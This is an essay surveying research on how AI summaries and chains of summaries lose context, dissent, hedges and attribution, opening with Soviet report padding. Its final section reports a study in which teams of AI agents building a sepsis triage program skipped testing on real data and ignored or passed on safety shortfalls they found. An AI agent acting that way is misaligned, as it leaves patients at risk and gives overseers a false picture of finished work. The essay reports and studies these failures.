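Western analysts knew about pripiski, the padding of output reports, and still thought Soviet industrial figures were good enough to work with. Allen mainly argues that planners needed accurate reports to send materials where factories needed them. In 1959 they still allocated 700 to 800 commodities this way. If a steel plant claimed metal it hadn't made, another factory would run short. A director could count 1 percent of next month's output toward this month's target, but then had to subtract it next month.

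The tank factory shows how this limits the damage. Its report for September 1943 was wrong by 44 percent of the monthly plan. But the factory built the missing tanks about two weeks late, and the gap was less than 4 percent of a year's plan. The report would have badly misled someone who needed tanks that week but made little difference to an economist studying annual production.

American experts visited plants with 40 percent of Soviet steel capacity and reported no falsification, although they doubted some of the data. During the Second World War, German troops captured a secret Soviet plan for 1941, which Americans later obtained. Its figures closely matched those the government had published. Nutter and colleagues take this match as evidence that Moscow didn't keep a second, truthful set of books, as does Allen. It is good evidence of that, but it doesn't rule out false reports from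 below, because Soviet planners could have been using the same wrong figures that the government published.

The reliability of a figure depended on the product. Nutter and colleagues expected the least fraud in goods that the government cared about most and could measure precisely, especially defense goods. They expected the most fraud in consumer goods, and thought output measured in bulk was easy to exaggerate. Harrison's party cases show a similar divide between industry and farming. The table leaves out the cases he couldn't classify, and some cases appear in more than one row.

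| How managers made up the shortfall | Cases | Share in farming | Average fraud, as a share of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used hidden reserves | 5 | 20% | 3% (one case) |
| Counted unfinished goods and delivered them later | 21 | 0% | 7% |
| Delivered poor goods, or none | 15 | 20% | 17% |
| Bought goods back or sold them twice | 23 | 96% | 18% |

The percentages in the last column come from only 26 cases in all, but the difference makes sense. A factory that needs steel can measure what arrives and notice if any is missing. Butter passes through many small farms and shops before it reaches households, which have no plan to compare it with. In 1958, officials in one district north of Moscow sent farm managers to buy 1.5 tons of dairy products from shops in other towns, then counted the products again as new deliveries.

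From 1933 to 1954, the government also openly reported the grain crop standing in the field in its official figures, instead of the smaller amount that farms brought in.

Totals for the whole economy were less reliable than figures for single products. The official index showed Soviet industrial production growing 27-fold between 1913 and 1955, while American production grew 4.7-fold. Soviet industry started at about 14 percent of the American level, so these growth rates would have brought it to about 80 percent by 1955. Nutter and colleagues estimated 23 percent, and even Soviet officials claimed only 36 percent. Much of that gap came from how statisticians combined and priced different goods, which could produce a misleading total even from honest factory reports.

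False reports do not distort growth rates if managers always exaggerate by the same proportion. The economist Alec Nove called this assumption the law of "equal cheating." If output rises from 100 to 110 and managers add 5 percent each year, the reports show 105 and 115.5, and growth is still 10 percent. If managers add 5 percent in the first year and 10 percent in the second, the reports show growth of about 15 percent.

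Harrison's evidence contradicts Nove's law. Party cases peaked during the war, in 1952 and in 1960, and the typical fraud was larger in years with more cases. A stricter search for offenders would probably have turned up more small frauds, so he concludes that managers were cheating more in those years. He still doubts that pripiski greatly distorted long-run growth figures, but thinks they may have distorted the figures for individual years. Published meat production for 1960 and 1961 was slightly below the 1959 figure, which suggests that statisticians removed at least some of the false deliveries. They never revised a figure after publishing it, so any false deliveries they missed stayed in the record.

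## What a single AI summary leaves out

An AI summary can lead its reader to a different decision even when every sentence in it is true, whereas harvest reports in China and output reports in the Soviet Union misled leaders because they contained false figures. On a call with investors, managers of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said that nobody could yet estimate how much business Golden Dome, a planned American missile defense system, might bring. They also warned that some older programs might still cause trouble. One AI summary named Golden Dome as a main source of new growth and left out both qualifications. A second AI model, used to judge what the call meant for the share price, rated the news neutral after reading the whole transcript and good after reading the summary.

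The example comes from *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which measures information fidelity and how often decisions flip in this way.

### How often the decision changed

The documents came from the S&P 100, a group of large American companies, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. They included transcripts of 297 earnings calls and, from 300 quarterly filings, the section in which managers explain the results. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, received a plain request to pick the 20 most important facts and write one bullet point for each. The summaries were 4 to 5 percent as long as their sources.

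Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, played the investor. They estimated the probability that a text pointed to a share return below −5 percent over the next quarter ("bear"), above 5 percent ("bull") or in between ("neutral"). Each model read each text three times. Write p(v) for the average probability of label v after reading the full source, and q(v) for the average after reading the summary. The decision is the label with the highest probability. For N documents, the two measures are

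flip rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[top(qᵢ) ≠ top(pᵢ)]  
total variation distance = ½ × Σᵥ |q(v) − p(v)|

The bracket equals 1 when a document's summary and source lead to different decisions, so the flip rate is the share of documents where this happens. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved between labels. Suppose the probabilities are 20 percent bear, 45 percent neutral and 35 percent bull for a filing, and 10, 40 and 50 percent for its summary. The distance is half the sum of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, or 0.15, and the decision flips from neutral to bull. If the summary's probabilities were instead 10, 70 and 20 percent, the distance would be larger, at 0.25, but the decision would still be neutral.

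Models can also change their answers when they read the same text again, so Lee and colleagues had them reread the full sources for comparison. The table shows the average results for the two investor models.

| What the investor model read | Flips, filings | Flips, calls | Distance, filings | Distance, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full source again | 7.0% | 5.7% | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| Summary from the plain request | 31.5% | 24.9% | 0.153 | 0.128 |
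| Merger of two models' plain summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% | 0.121 | 0.114 |
| Summary from a request to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| The better of two such summaries, after an audit against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% | 0.096 | 0.106 |
| Source with uninformative words deleted (LLMLingua) | 49.8% | 59.7% | 0.218 | 0.276 |

Plain summaries flipped 31.5 percent of the decisions on filings, while rereading flipped 7.0 percent, so readers' inconsistency explains only a small part of the result. Four models received the plain request, and each one's summaries flipped more than twice as many decisions as rereading did. Lee and colleagues also varied the summary limit from 5 to 40 bullet points on 150 of the documents. Longer summaries moved the probabilities less, but they still flipped decisions at well above the rereading rate.

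### Facts without their context

To find out what the summaries left out, Lee and colleagues used a model to split each source into individual facts and label them. A headline fact is a main result, such as an 8 percent rise in sales. A context fact, such as one large order accounting for most of that rise, affects how an investor should read a headline fact. Everything else is boilerplate. Context made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but only 9 percent of those in the plain summaries. The calls were shorter, so more of their context fit into 20 bullet points.

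Lee and colleagues then took the plain summaries that had flipped a decision and added the missing context facts. For filings, this restored the original decision in 37 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 percent when they added the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. For calls, the missing context facts restored it in 33 percent of cases, compared with 19 to 27 percent for the other facts.

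In 100 filings with about 32 flips, restoring the context would therefore reverse about 12 of the flips, and restoring other facts would reverse 5 or 6. Missing context matters, but it doesn't explain most of the flips. The test also favors context somewhat, because the labeling model had instructions to call a fact "context" if removing it would change how the investor model read a headline, and such facts were likely to have more effect than boilerplate.

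The simplest remedy was to ask the summarizing model to keep the comparisons, caveats and offsetting evidence that give each point its meaning. With this new request, flips on filings fell to 21.2 percent, but the improvement on calls was too small to distinguish from chance.

Two details of the requests make this drop harder to interpret. The plain request included a rule against combining facts in one bullet point, which practically encourages the model to separate a result from its caveat. The request for context also included the fact that someone would use the summary to make a bear, neutral or bull judgment, and an instruction to preserve the source's direction and confidence. A subordinate who doesn't yet know which decision a report will inform couldn't give an assistant such precise instructions.

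In the audit, two models each write a summary with context, and an AI agent checks the points where they differ against the source. It then picks the summary that overstates less or, if they are about equal, the one that covers more. The agent may not edit the text, because in early trials its edits made summaries less faithful to the source. In the Lockheed Martin case, it chose a summary that kept both qualifications. The audit cost about 3 cents per filing, compared with about 2 cents for a plain summary. It reduced flips on filings to 19.5 percent, clearly fewer than with plain summaries. Asking for context alone reduced them to 21.2 percent, and the difference between that and the audit could be chance.

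### Why models tilt the same source differently

When two of the four models summarized the same document after the plain request, their summaries led to the same decision only about 75 percent of the time. Some of that disagreement arises because rereading the same text can lead to a different decision. But the models also differed in direction, so a company that looked worse in one model's summaries could look better in another's.

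A model can slant a summary just by choosing which facts to keep. Suppose a filing contains 15 encouraging facts and 15 discouraging ones of about equal importance, and the summary has room for 20. A model that ranks sales growth highly might keep 13 encouraging facts and 7 discouraging ones, while a model that gives more weight to debts and lawsuits might do the reverse. Both summaries are accurate, but neither reflects the filing's even balance of good and bad news. Lee and colleagues did not trace the models' preferences to a cause, but differences in training are the most likely one.

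Merging the summaries of two models reduced flips on filings from 31.5 to 25.6 percent, which is consistent with their tilts partly canceling out. An organization that uses a single model everywhere does not get this benefit.

Models can also change a source's tone. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small, now old models summarize news interviews and product reviews. The summary's tone differed from the source's in 21.86 percent of cases, such as when a positive review became a neutral summary. A model judged the tone, so some of the apparent changes may be its mistakes. About 6 percent of summaries drew noticeably more on the first third of the text than on the middle.

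### Models in place of executives

Lee and colleagues used small language models as the decision-makers in their study, rather than executives, and told the models not to use any knowledge of a company beyond the text provided. An executive might remember last quarter's warning, notice that this quarter's summary doesn't mention it, and call someone. Executives may therefore change their decisions less often than the models did. But a tired executive who reads only the first five bullet points could do worse.

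A flip is also not necessarily a mistake. The study judges each decision against the one made from the full source, but a small model may misread a long filing that a good summary would have made clear. In one part of the study, Lee and colleagues instead put the summaries into a commercial product that forecasts share returns, and measured how well its rankings of companies matched the actual returns. Forecasts from audited summaries scored 8.3 percent better than forecasts from the full documents and 23.8 percent better than forecasts from plain summaries. Plain summaries must therefore have scored about an eighth worse than the full documents. The paper reports only these relative changes, without margins of error.

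### Dropped qualifiers

Summaries of research lose context too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. One trial had found that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo for 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. A doctor who reads only the summary doesn't learn the doses or how long the trial lasted, and may believe that the trial's conclusion covered safety.

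Peters and Chin-Yee counted three kinds of broad conclusion: claims about a whole category instead of the people in the study, findings stated in the present tense instead of the past, and recommendations. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts contained at least one.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
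| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Some of these changes hardly matter. A summary counts as broader if it changes "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding that links surgery to less cancer, but few readers would act differently because of the tense. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025. The three Claude models' conclusions were not significantly broader than the abstracts' conclusions, so compression doesn't have to broaden them.

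Human experts did better on a similar task. *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had published specialists' summaries of 100 medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in AI summaries of those articles as in the specialists' versions.

Across the models, a request to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously suggest that the request may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. It may also have had this effect because it is vague. Unlike the request for context in the later study by Lee and colleagues, it doesn't mention caveats or comparisons. Nobody has tried both requests on the same texts, so this explanation is a guess.

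Some qualifiers may disappear before anyone summarizes the text. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may," "suggest" and "likely" became 22.8 percent less frequent in machine learning abstracts after language models came into use. If the same happens in offices, a subordinate's AI-assisted draft may already sound more certain than its author is.

### Lost dissent and lost attribution

An assistant that merges many texts has to decide how much space to give a view that few people hold. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines this with two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. For each question, 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. Language models summarized all 1,000 opinions, and a program trained on human ratings scored how well the summary represented each opinion on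 a scale from 0 to 1.

Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. These gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the best and worst of 18 models in the main benchmark differed by only about 0.07 in overall score. For random groups of similar relative size, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002. When the researchers instead used software to pick out opinions with unusual reasoning, the gaps averaged 0.03 and 0.04.

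Part of the first gap may have little to do with dissent. People who felt they were in the minority often wrote that they weren't sure, and a vague opinion is harder to represent. The scoring program also agreed only moderately with human raters.

Many summarizing systems treat a view as more important the more often it appears, according to Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. This makes sense for a survey of public opinion but is dangerous for safety reports. If 39 inspectors find nothing wrong and one finds a cracked bearing, the minister most needs to hear about the cracked bearing.

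A model can also give one side of a dispute without mentioning that there is another. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives the example of a contaminated drug that was recalled. The company blamed a supplier of solvent, but investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. An AI summary of the news reports mentioned only the supplier. An official who relied on this summary to decide whether to inspect the plant would have seen no reason to.

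A summary also presents a disputed claim as fact when it leaves out who made the claim. "The contractor says the bearing is safe" turns into "the bearing is safe," and the reader can no longer ask whether the contractor has an interest in the answer. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, looked for such changes in AI summaries of about 2,000 news articles. On average, AI judges found them in 44.9 percent of summaries and found that 43.7 percent left out something substantial that length didn't force them to omit. The summaries were about 55 percent as long as the articles, so there was usually room for a short attribution such as "police said."

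These percentages are very uncertain. The judges differed so much in strictness that the standard deviation for lost attribution was 24.5 percentage points. They agreed much more closely that summaries rarely hide who committed a harmful act (1.4 percent of cases).

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found the same fault in three commercial tools, ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM. They asked the tools questions about a collection of documents on the proposed American ban of TikTok. One answer took a senator's opinion about the app's dangers, given at a hearing, and stated it as fact. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported claim, but few of these involved invented names or numbers, so a reader who checks only names and figures would miss most of them. The sample was small and one person assessed all of it, so the study is better evidence of the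 kind of error than of how often it occurs.

### Detail and length

In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) measured how much more a longer summary can hold, using two terms from information theory. Rate is the summary's length in words. Distortion is how many of a set of questions about the source a reader can't answer from the summary.

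The theory gives a best possible result. Let r₁ be the number of words in the shortest statement that answers one of the questions, r₂ the number in the next shortest, and so on. The fewest words that can answer k questions are then

R(N − k) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ

Suppose five facts take 5, 8, 10, 15 and 30 words to state. A 25-word summary can hold the first three, which take 23 words, but it leaves out the other two, so the distortion is 2. This calculation treats all facts at the same level of detail as equally important, so the most efficient summary drops the longest ones. Conditions and caveats make a fact longer. "The bridge is safe" takes 4 words, but "the bridge is safe at present loads if someone inspects it every month" takes 13. A summary can therefore score well on this measure and still omit the condition that should decide whether the bridge stays open.

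For the experiment, GPT-5.2 sorted the content of long passages into levels, from general to detailed, and wrote multiple-choice questions for each level. Other models summarized the passages at increasing lengths, and GPT-4.1 mini answered the questions from the summaries alone. Small models did about as well as large ones when summaries were under about 300 words, but large models made better use of the space beyond about 500 words, where small models hardly improved. One small model's summaries sometimes got worse as they grew longer, perhaps because contradictions or invented details in them led GPT-4.1 mini to wrong answers.

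When the request set a limit, the summaries that Lee and colleagues tested were around 250 to 330 words long. If the pattern holds for financial documents, a larger model might not have preserved much more at that length. But Gong and colleagues measured facts, not decisions, and a larger model might still choose its facts better.

Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* found a similar problem in long AI summaries of local government transcripts, which contained only about half the facts in long summaries written by people. The tools did well on short summaries. People took three to four hours to write each long summary, while the tools took about a minute. The best of the four tools was ChatGPT-4o, which is no longer a recent model.

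### Compared with summaries people write at work

Lee and colleagues didn't ask people to summarize the filings. A deputy's summary, limited to 20 bullet points, would also have flipped some decisions, but nobody knows whether the share would have been higher or lower than 31.5 percent. The available comparisons between people and AI models measure the quality of summaries, not the decisions readers make from them.

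*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, found that human raters preferred summaries written by people, without knowing who or what had written them. Human summaries beat those of each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 66 to 90 percent of direct comparisons. On scales from 1 to 5, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence, or how well the text fits together. Readers without the source can judge coherence but not what is missing, so they may trust the wrong summary. However, the human summaries came from research datasets, and their writers may have had more time than most office workers.

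*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compares 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital in April 2025, each with one generated by AI and one that a doctor wrote as part of the job. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the AI versions less complete, equally correct and more concise, and the total scores were the same. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5 percent of cases and the AI summary in 85.3 percent.

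*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports a contrary result. For 100 hospital admissions, doctors revised accounts of each patient's stay to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5 percent of the text in AI versions and 44.8 percent in versions written by other doctors. The two results may be compatible. Editors notice repetition more easily than omissions, so AI versions that were shorter but less complete could need fewer edits.

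In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), experts' summaries of medical literature received the highest ratings for completeness and usefulness. Claude Sonnet's scores were not significantly lower, but the study had only 50 evaluations and could have missed a moderate difference.

The closest case to a minister's office is a 2024 trial at Australia's corporate regulator. It compared staff summaries of public submissions with summaries by a model that was already out of date. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reports that reviewers thought the AI summaries might create extra work because someone would have to check them against the submissions.

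Sometimes the missing information was never in the material the model received. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared humanitarian organizations' reports on five disasters with reports that AI models wrote from social media posts. For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best AI reports covered the expected topics about as fully as the professional ones. But across the three disasters with the most data, AI reports contained only 5 to 11 percent of the official figures published the same day.

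The posts seemed to contain at most a fifth of the official figures. Even that estimate was too high, because when Kumar checked 25 of the apparent matches by hand, only 4 referred to the same thing. AI reports also gave the date and the responsible organization less often than professional reports did. A reader who checked only that every heading had text under it would have noticed none of this.

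## Summaries of summaries

In the experiments on financial filings, the summarizing model read the full source. In a hierarchy, only the first model reads the full source, and each later one works from an earlier summary. Suppose an AI assistant turns a bridge team's notes into a department digest, then a division brief, then one page for the minister.

| Document | Sentence about the bridge | Lost at this step |
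|---|---|---|
| Team's notes | The contractor thinks the Mill Lane bridge is probably safe until spring if trucks over 20 tons stay off it, based on tests of two of its six bearings. | |
| Department digest | The contractor considers the Mill Lane bridge safe until spring if trucks over 20 tons stay off it. | "Probably"; the four untested bearings |
| Division brief | The Mill Lane bridge is safe until spring with a weight limit. | Who made the judgment; the 20 tons |
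| Minister's page | The division's bridges are safe until spring. | The weight limit; the bridge's name |

Each step drops only a few words, but the final summary gives a minister deciding on repairs no reason to pay for them before winter.

The division's model can't restore the omitted fact that the bearings were untested. If the digest describes a fully tested bridge in the same words, the model can't distinguish the two bridges, just as the minister couldn't distinguish two districts that both reported a "high" need. The model could add that more tests may be needed, but the digest would equally justify adding this for the fully tested bridge, which needs none.

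Information theory has a general rule for this, the data processing inequality, which *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) applies to stored summaries:

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

X is the original text, Z is a summary of it, and A is the answer to a question that someone asks later. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If contractors tested all six bearings on half the bridges and only two on the rest, notes that show how many were tested on a given bridge provide one bit of information. A digest that leaves out the number, and gives no other clue to it, provides zero bits on that question. *ConCise* (2026) extends the rule to a series of summaries. Information about a fact can't increase from one summary to the next unless a later step gets the fact from somewhere else.

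Other work may come to depend on the shortened version. If a scheduling agent reads the brief and sends the repair crew elsewhere, the schedule looks like further evidence that the bridge is sound. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) names this problem, in which a system acts on an unsettled judgment and then treats it as settled. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

### What survives a chain

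Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a chain much like this one. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 items in it, including names, sums, votes, quotations and hedges. They gave the article to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received the output with the same request, and so on for 100 steps. They repeated the chain 100 times.

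On average, 8.8 of the 26 items survived, in a text of about 50 words. The city's name survived in every chain. Hedges and claims had a half-life of one step, and percentages and quotations lasted little longer. The model's final rewrite for a human reader recovered almost nothing, raising the average from 8.7 items to 8.8.

Nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps, whereas Williamson assumed that every step keeps the same share, α. For 34 percent to survive 100 steps at a constant rate, each step would have to keep 98.9 percent, which would leave about 21 items after 20 steps. Only about nine were left by then, and the number hardly changed afterwards. Items that survive the early steps tend to last, but an organization with three rounds of summarizing has only the early steps, where the losses are heaviest.

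A second experiment used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, they started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 rounds of summarizing they had all settled near 4.4. The tentative texts became firmer and the assertive ones milder, so a reader could barely tell which claims had started as guesses and which as established results.

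In a third experiment, the original text presented three views on data privacy, and on average fewer than one was still recognizable at the end of the chain. Ghafouri and Ferrara detected the views by keywords, so they may have missed any that survived in other words. People who read texts from the ends of such chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

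The test of facts used one article and one model, and none of its steps merged several reports. The model cut three-quarters of the text without being given a target length.

### When nothing needs to be cut

Facts can change even when a model is told to keep them all. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate texts from English into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 short texts each from collections of book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Another model split the results into single statements and checked each one against the original.

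One news item originally reported that a truck driver was fined because slabs fell off the truck and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, the fine had gone to a bus, and after 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. Translation through French, German or Dutch distorted the text much less. When each round went through four languages and two models alternated at random, only about 5 percent of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds.

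In tests on 30 news articles, two changes helped preserve accuracy. One was lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. With the temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady without recovering, while at the highest setting it kept falling. The other was a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail.

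Translation resembles reporting in that each step works only from the last version, but a summarizer has to leave things out and a translator should not. The models also date from 2023 and 2024 and were small even then, so the rates of loss are a poor guide to current systems.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested larger and newer models on real work documents from 52 fields. Each task paired an edit with its reverse, so a perfect model would return the original document. For example, a model split a nonprofit's ledger into files by type of expense, then merged them back into one ledger in date order. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had damaged about 25 percent of the content on average, and the average for all 19 models was 50 percent.

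A report goes through fewer steps than that. After four edits, the three best models had damaged between 6 and 11 percent. But the damage was uneven. About 80 percent of it came from a few bad rounds, each of which lowered a document's score by at least 10 points out of 100. By the twentieth edit, half of Claude Opus 4.6's documents had been through at least one such round. A manager who spot-checks two or three steps could easily find nothing wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice because the page still looks complete.

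These tasks had no page limit, so the study doesn't measure what a summarizer chooses to leave out. It is more relevant to the middle of a hierarchy, where an assistant combines reports. Splitting, merging and classifying were among the hardest operations for GPT-5.2, the model Laban and colleagues examined for this. Models have improved quickly. GPT-4o kept 15 percent of the content after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 72 percent. Today's models are newer and probably lose less.

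### Reports that are updated every week

Many status reports are written by an AI assistant that works each week's new material into the previous week's version. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a similar process in AI agents that keep notes on problems they have solved.

GPT-5.4 solved 19 visual puzzles without notes. It then wrote notes from the correct solutions and updated them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote the notes in a single pass from all the solutions, it still solved all 19.

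Zhang and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model had already solved, so some of the drop might have been due to chance. In a fairer comparison, with ten repeat runs on 33 puzzles, the average success rate was 58.5 percent without notes, 55.1 percent after one round of updates and 38.5 percent after ten rounds.

They then changed what the model could do at each update, to find out which part of the process did the damage.

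| How the model kept its notes | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old notes at each update | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original solutions and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

The model degraded its old notes by editing them, and seeing them also impaired its understanding of new material. Some of the loss came from the first round of condensing, since even the best set of notes did worse than the originals. The notes often left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, much as the division brief left out the 20 tons. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) had earlier described a cruder failure, in which a model asked to rewrite a long set of notes made it short and much less useful.

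The percentages don't apply directly to status reports, because an agent's notes are lessons for future tasks, while a status report mostly records facts. But the routine is much the same, and a stronger model doesn't remove the problem. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without notes. With full control over its own notes, it peaked at 80 percent and then fell to 68 percent.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the effect of condensing once from the effect of condensing repeatedly. Eight agents took turns playing one round each of a small text game with hidden rules, and each left the next player a note of at most 300 characters. In the ordinary chain, each agent wrote its note after seeing only the previous note and one round of play. In another version, the agent could also read the full record of earlier rounds, but the next player still received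 only the note.

Liu compared both chains with a single agent that played all eight rounds and remembered everything. In the ten games where the ordinary chain fell furthest behind that agent, access to the record closed 82 percent of the gap for GPT-6 Astra, 70 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40 percent for a weaker model. Across all 56 games, it closed about 60 percent of the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Different instructions to the writer, such as keeping a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, made little difference. This is compatible with what Mohamed and colleagues found about strict prompts. A prompt can tell a model to keep the information it is given, but the players often hadn't worked out the rule yet, and the clues to it had disappeared with the earlier rounds. Monthly reports on a bridge would have the same problem if a bearing shifted by a millimeter a month. Each month's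 writer may reasonably leave out one millimeter, and only someone with the whole year's notes would see that the bearing had moved twelve.

### When every level uses the same model

Two summarizers make independent errors if a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other makes it too. They make shared errors if they tend to get the same facts wrong. The difference determines how much a leader learns when two reports agree.

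Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a supplier has sold faulty bearings to two departments. If it has, both teams' notes mention the fault, but each department's digest has a 20 percent chance of dropping it. If neither digest mentions a fault, the chance that the bearings are faulty falls to about 1 in 226, provided the omissions are independent. If both departments use the same model and it always drops the fault from both digests or from neither, the chance falls only to 1 in 46. It would be the same after reading one digest, so the second provides no further evidence.

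*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compared which facts 13 models kept when they summarized medical abstracts, research papers and meeting transcripts. Each model kept much the same facts when it repeated the task, and different models kept broadly similar ones. The facts kept by two models from the same family did not consistently overlap more than those kept by two from different families, so buying from a second company may bring less independence than a leader expects. For clinical trials, the study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more, so someone who reads several 50-word summaries might not find these details in any of them.

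The models in that study are from 2023 and 2024, and their priorities matched human experts' views of importance only weakly. The study's results are compatible with the finding by Lee and colleagues that different models slant the same filing differently, because models can agree on most of the facts and still differ on enough of them to change a close decision.

Models also make the same errors on tests with right and wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent.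 Some of this agreement is chance, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, far fewer than the ways a summary can go wrong.

Using different models can help or hurt, depending on how an organization arranges them. Suppose two models each keep 80 of 100 facts, and their omissions are unrelated. If both summarize the original and someone merges the results, the merged summary can contain up to 96 facts if it is long enough. If the second model instead summarizes the first one's summary, only 64 facts remain. Using the same model for both steps might preserve nearly all of the first 80. Mixing models can still balance tone in a chain, because a second model that leans negative can offset a first that leans positive.

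Lee and colleagues found that merging two models' summaries of the same filing reduced decision flips. The evidence on chains comes from Mohamed and colleagues, who tested small models. With French, a chain that mixed two models lost slightly more than either did alone. With Thai, it did better than the weaker model and worse than the stronger one. When the models rephrased English news articles, the text drifted faster with two models than with either alone, and fastest with three. None of these studies compared reports sent up a hierarchy using one model at every level with reports sent up using several, so the effect on a leader's decisions is still an inference.

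### When each agent leaves the checking to others

A group of AI agents can also fail because each does its own part and assumes another will look after the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight coders. The job was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose what to give up.

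The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's ability or its behavior alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

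In transcripts of the sepsis task, the teams' agents were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it, and some ignored the problem or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84 percent of the safety gap in the sepsis task but only 16 percent in the recommender task, where even that could be chance. The researchers observed these behaviors and did not assign them, so the percentages don't prove what caused the gap.

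Reviews by colleagues or the manager did not reliably help, nor did a group chat or telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's files. The document alone hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious.

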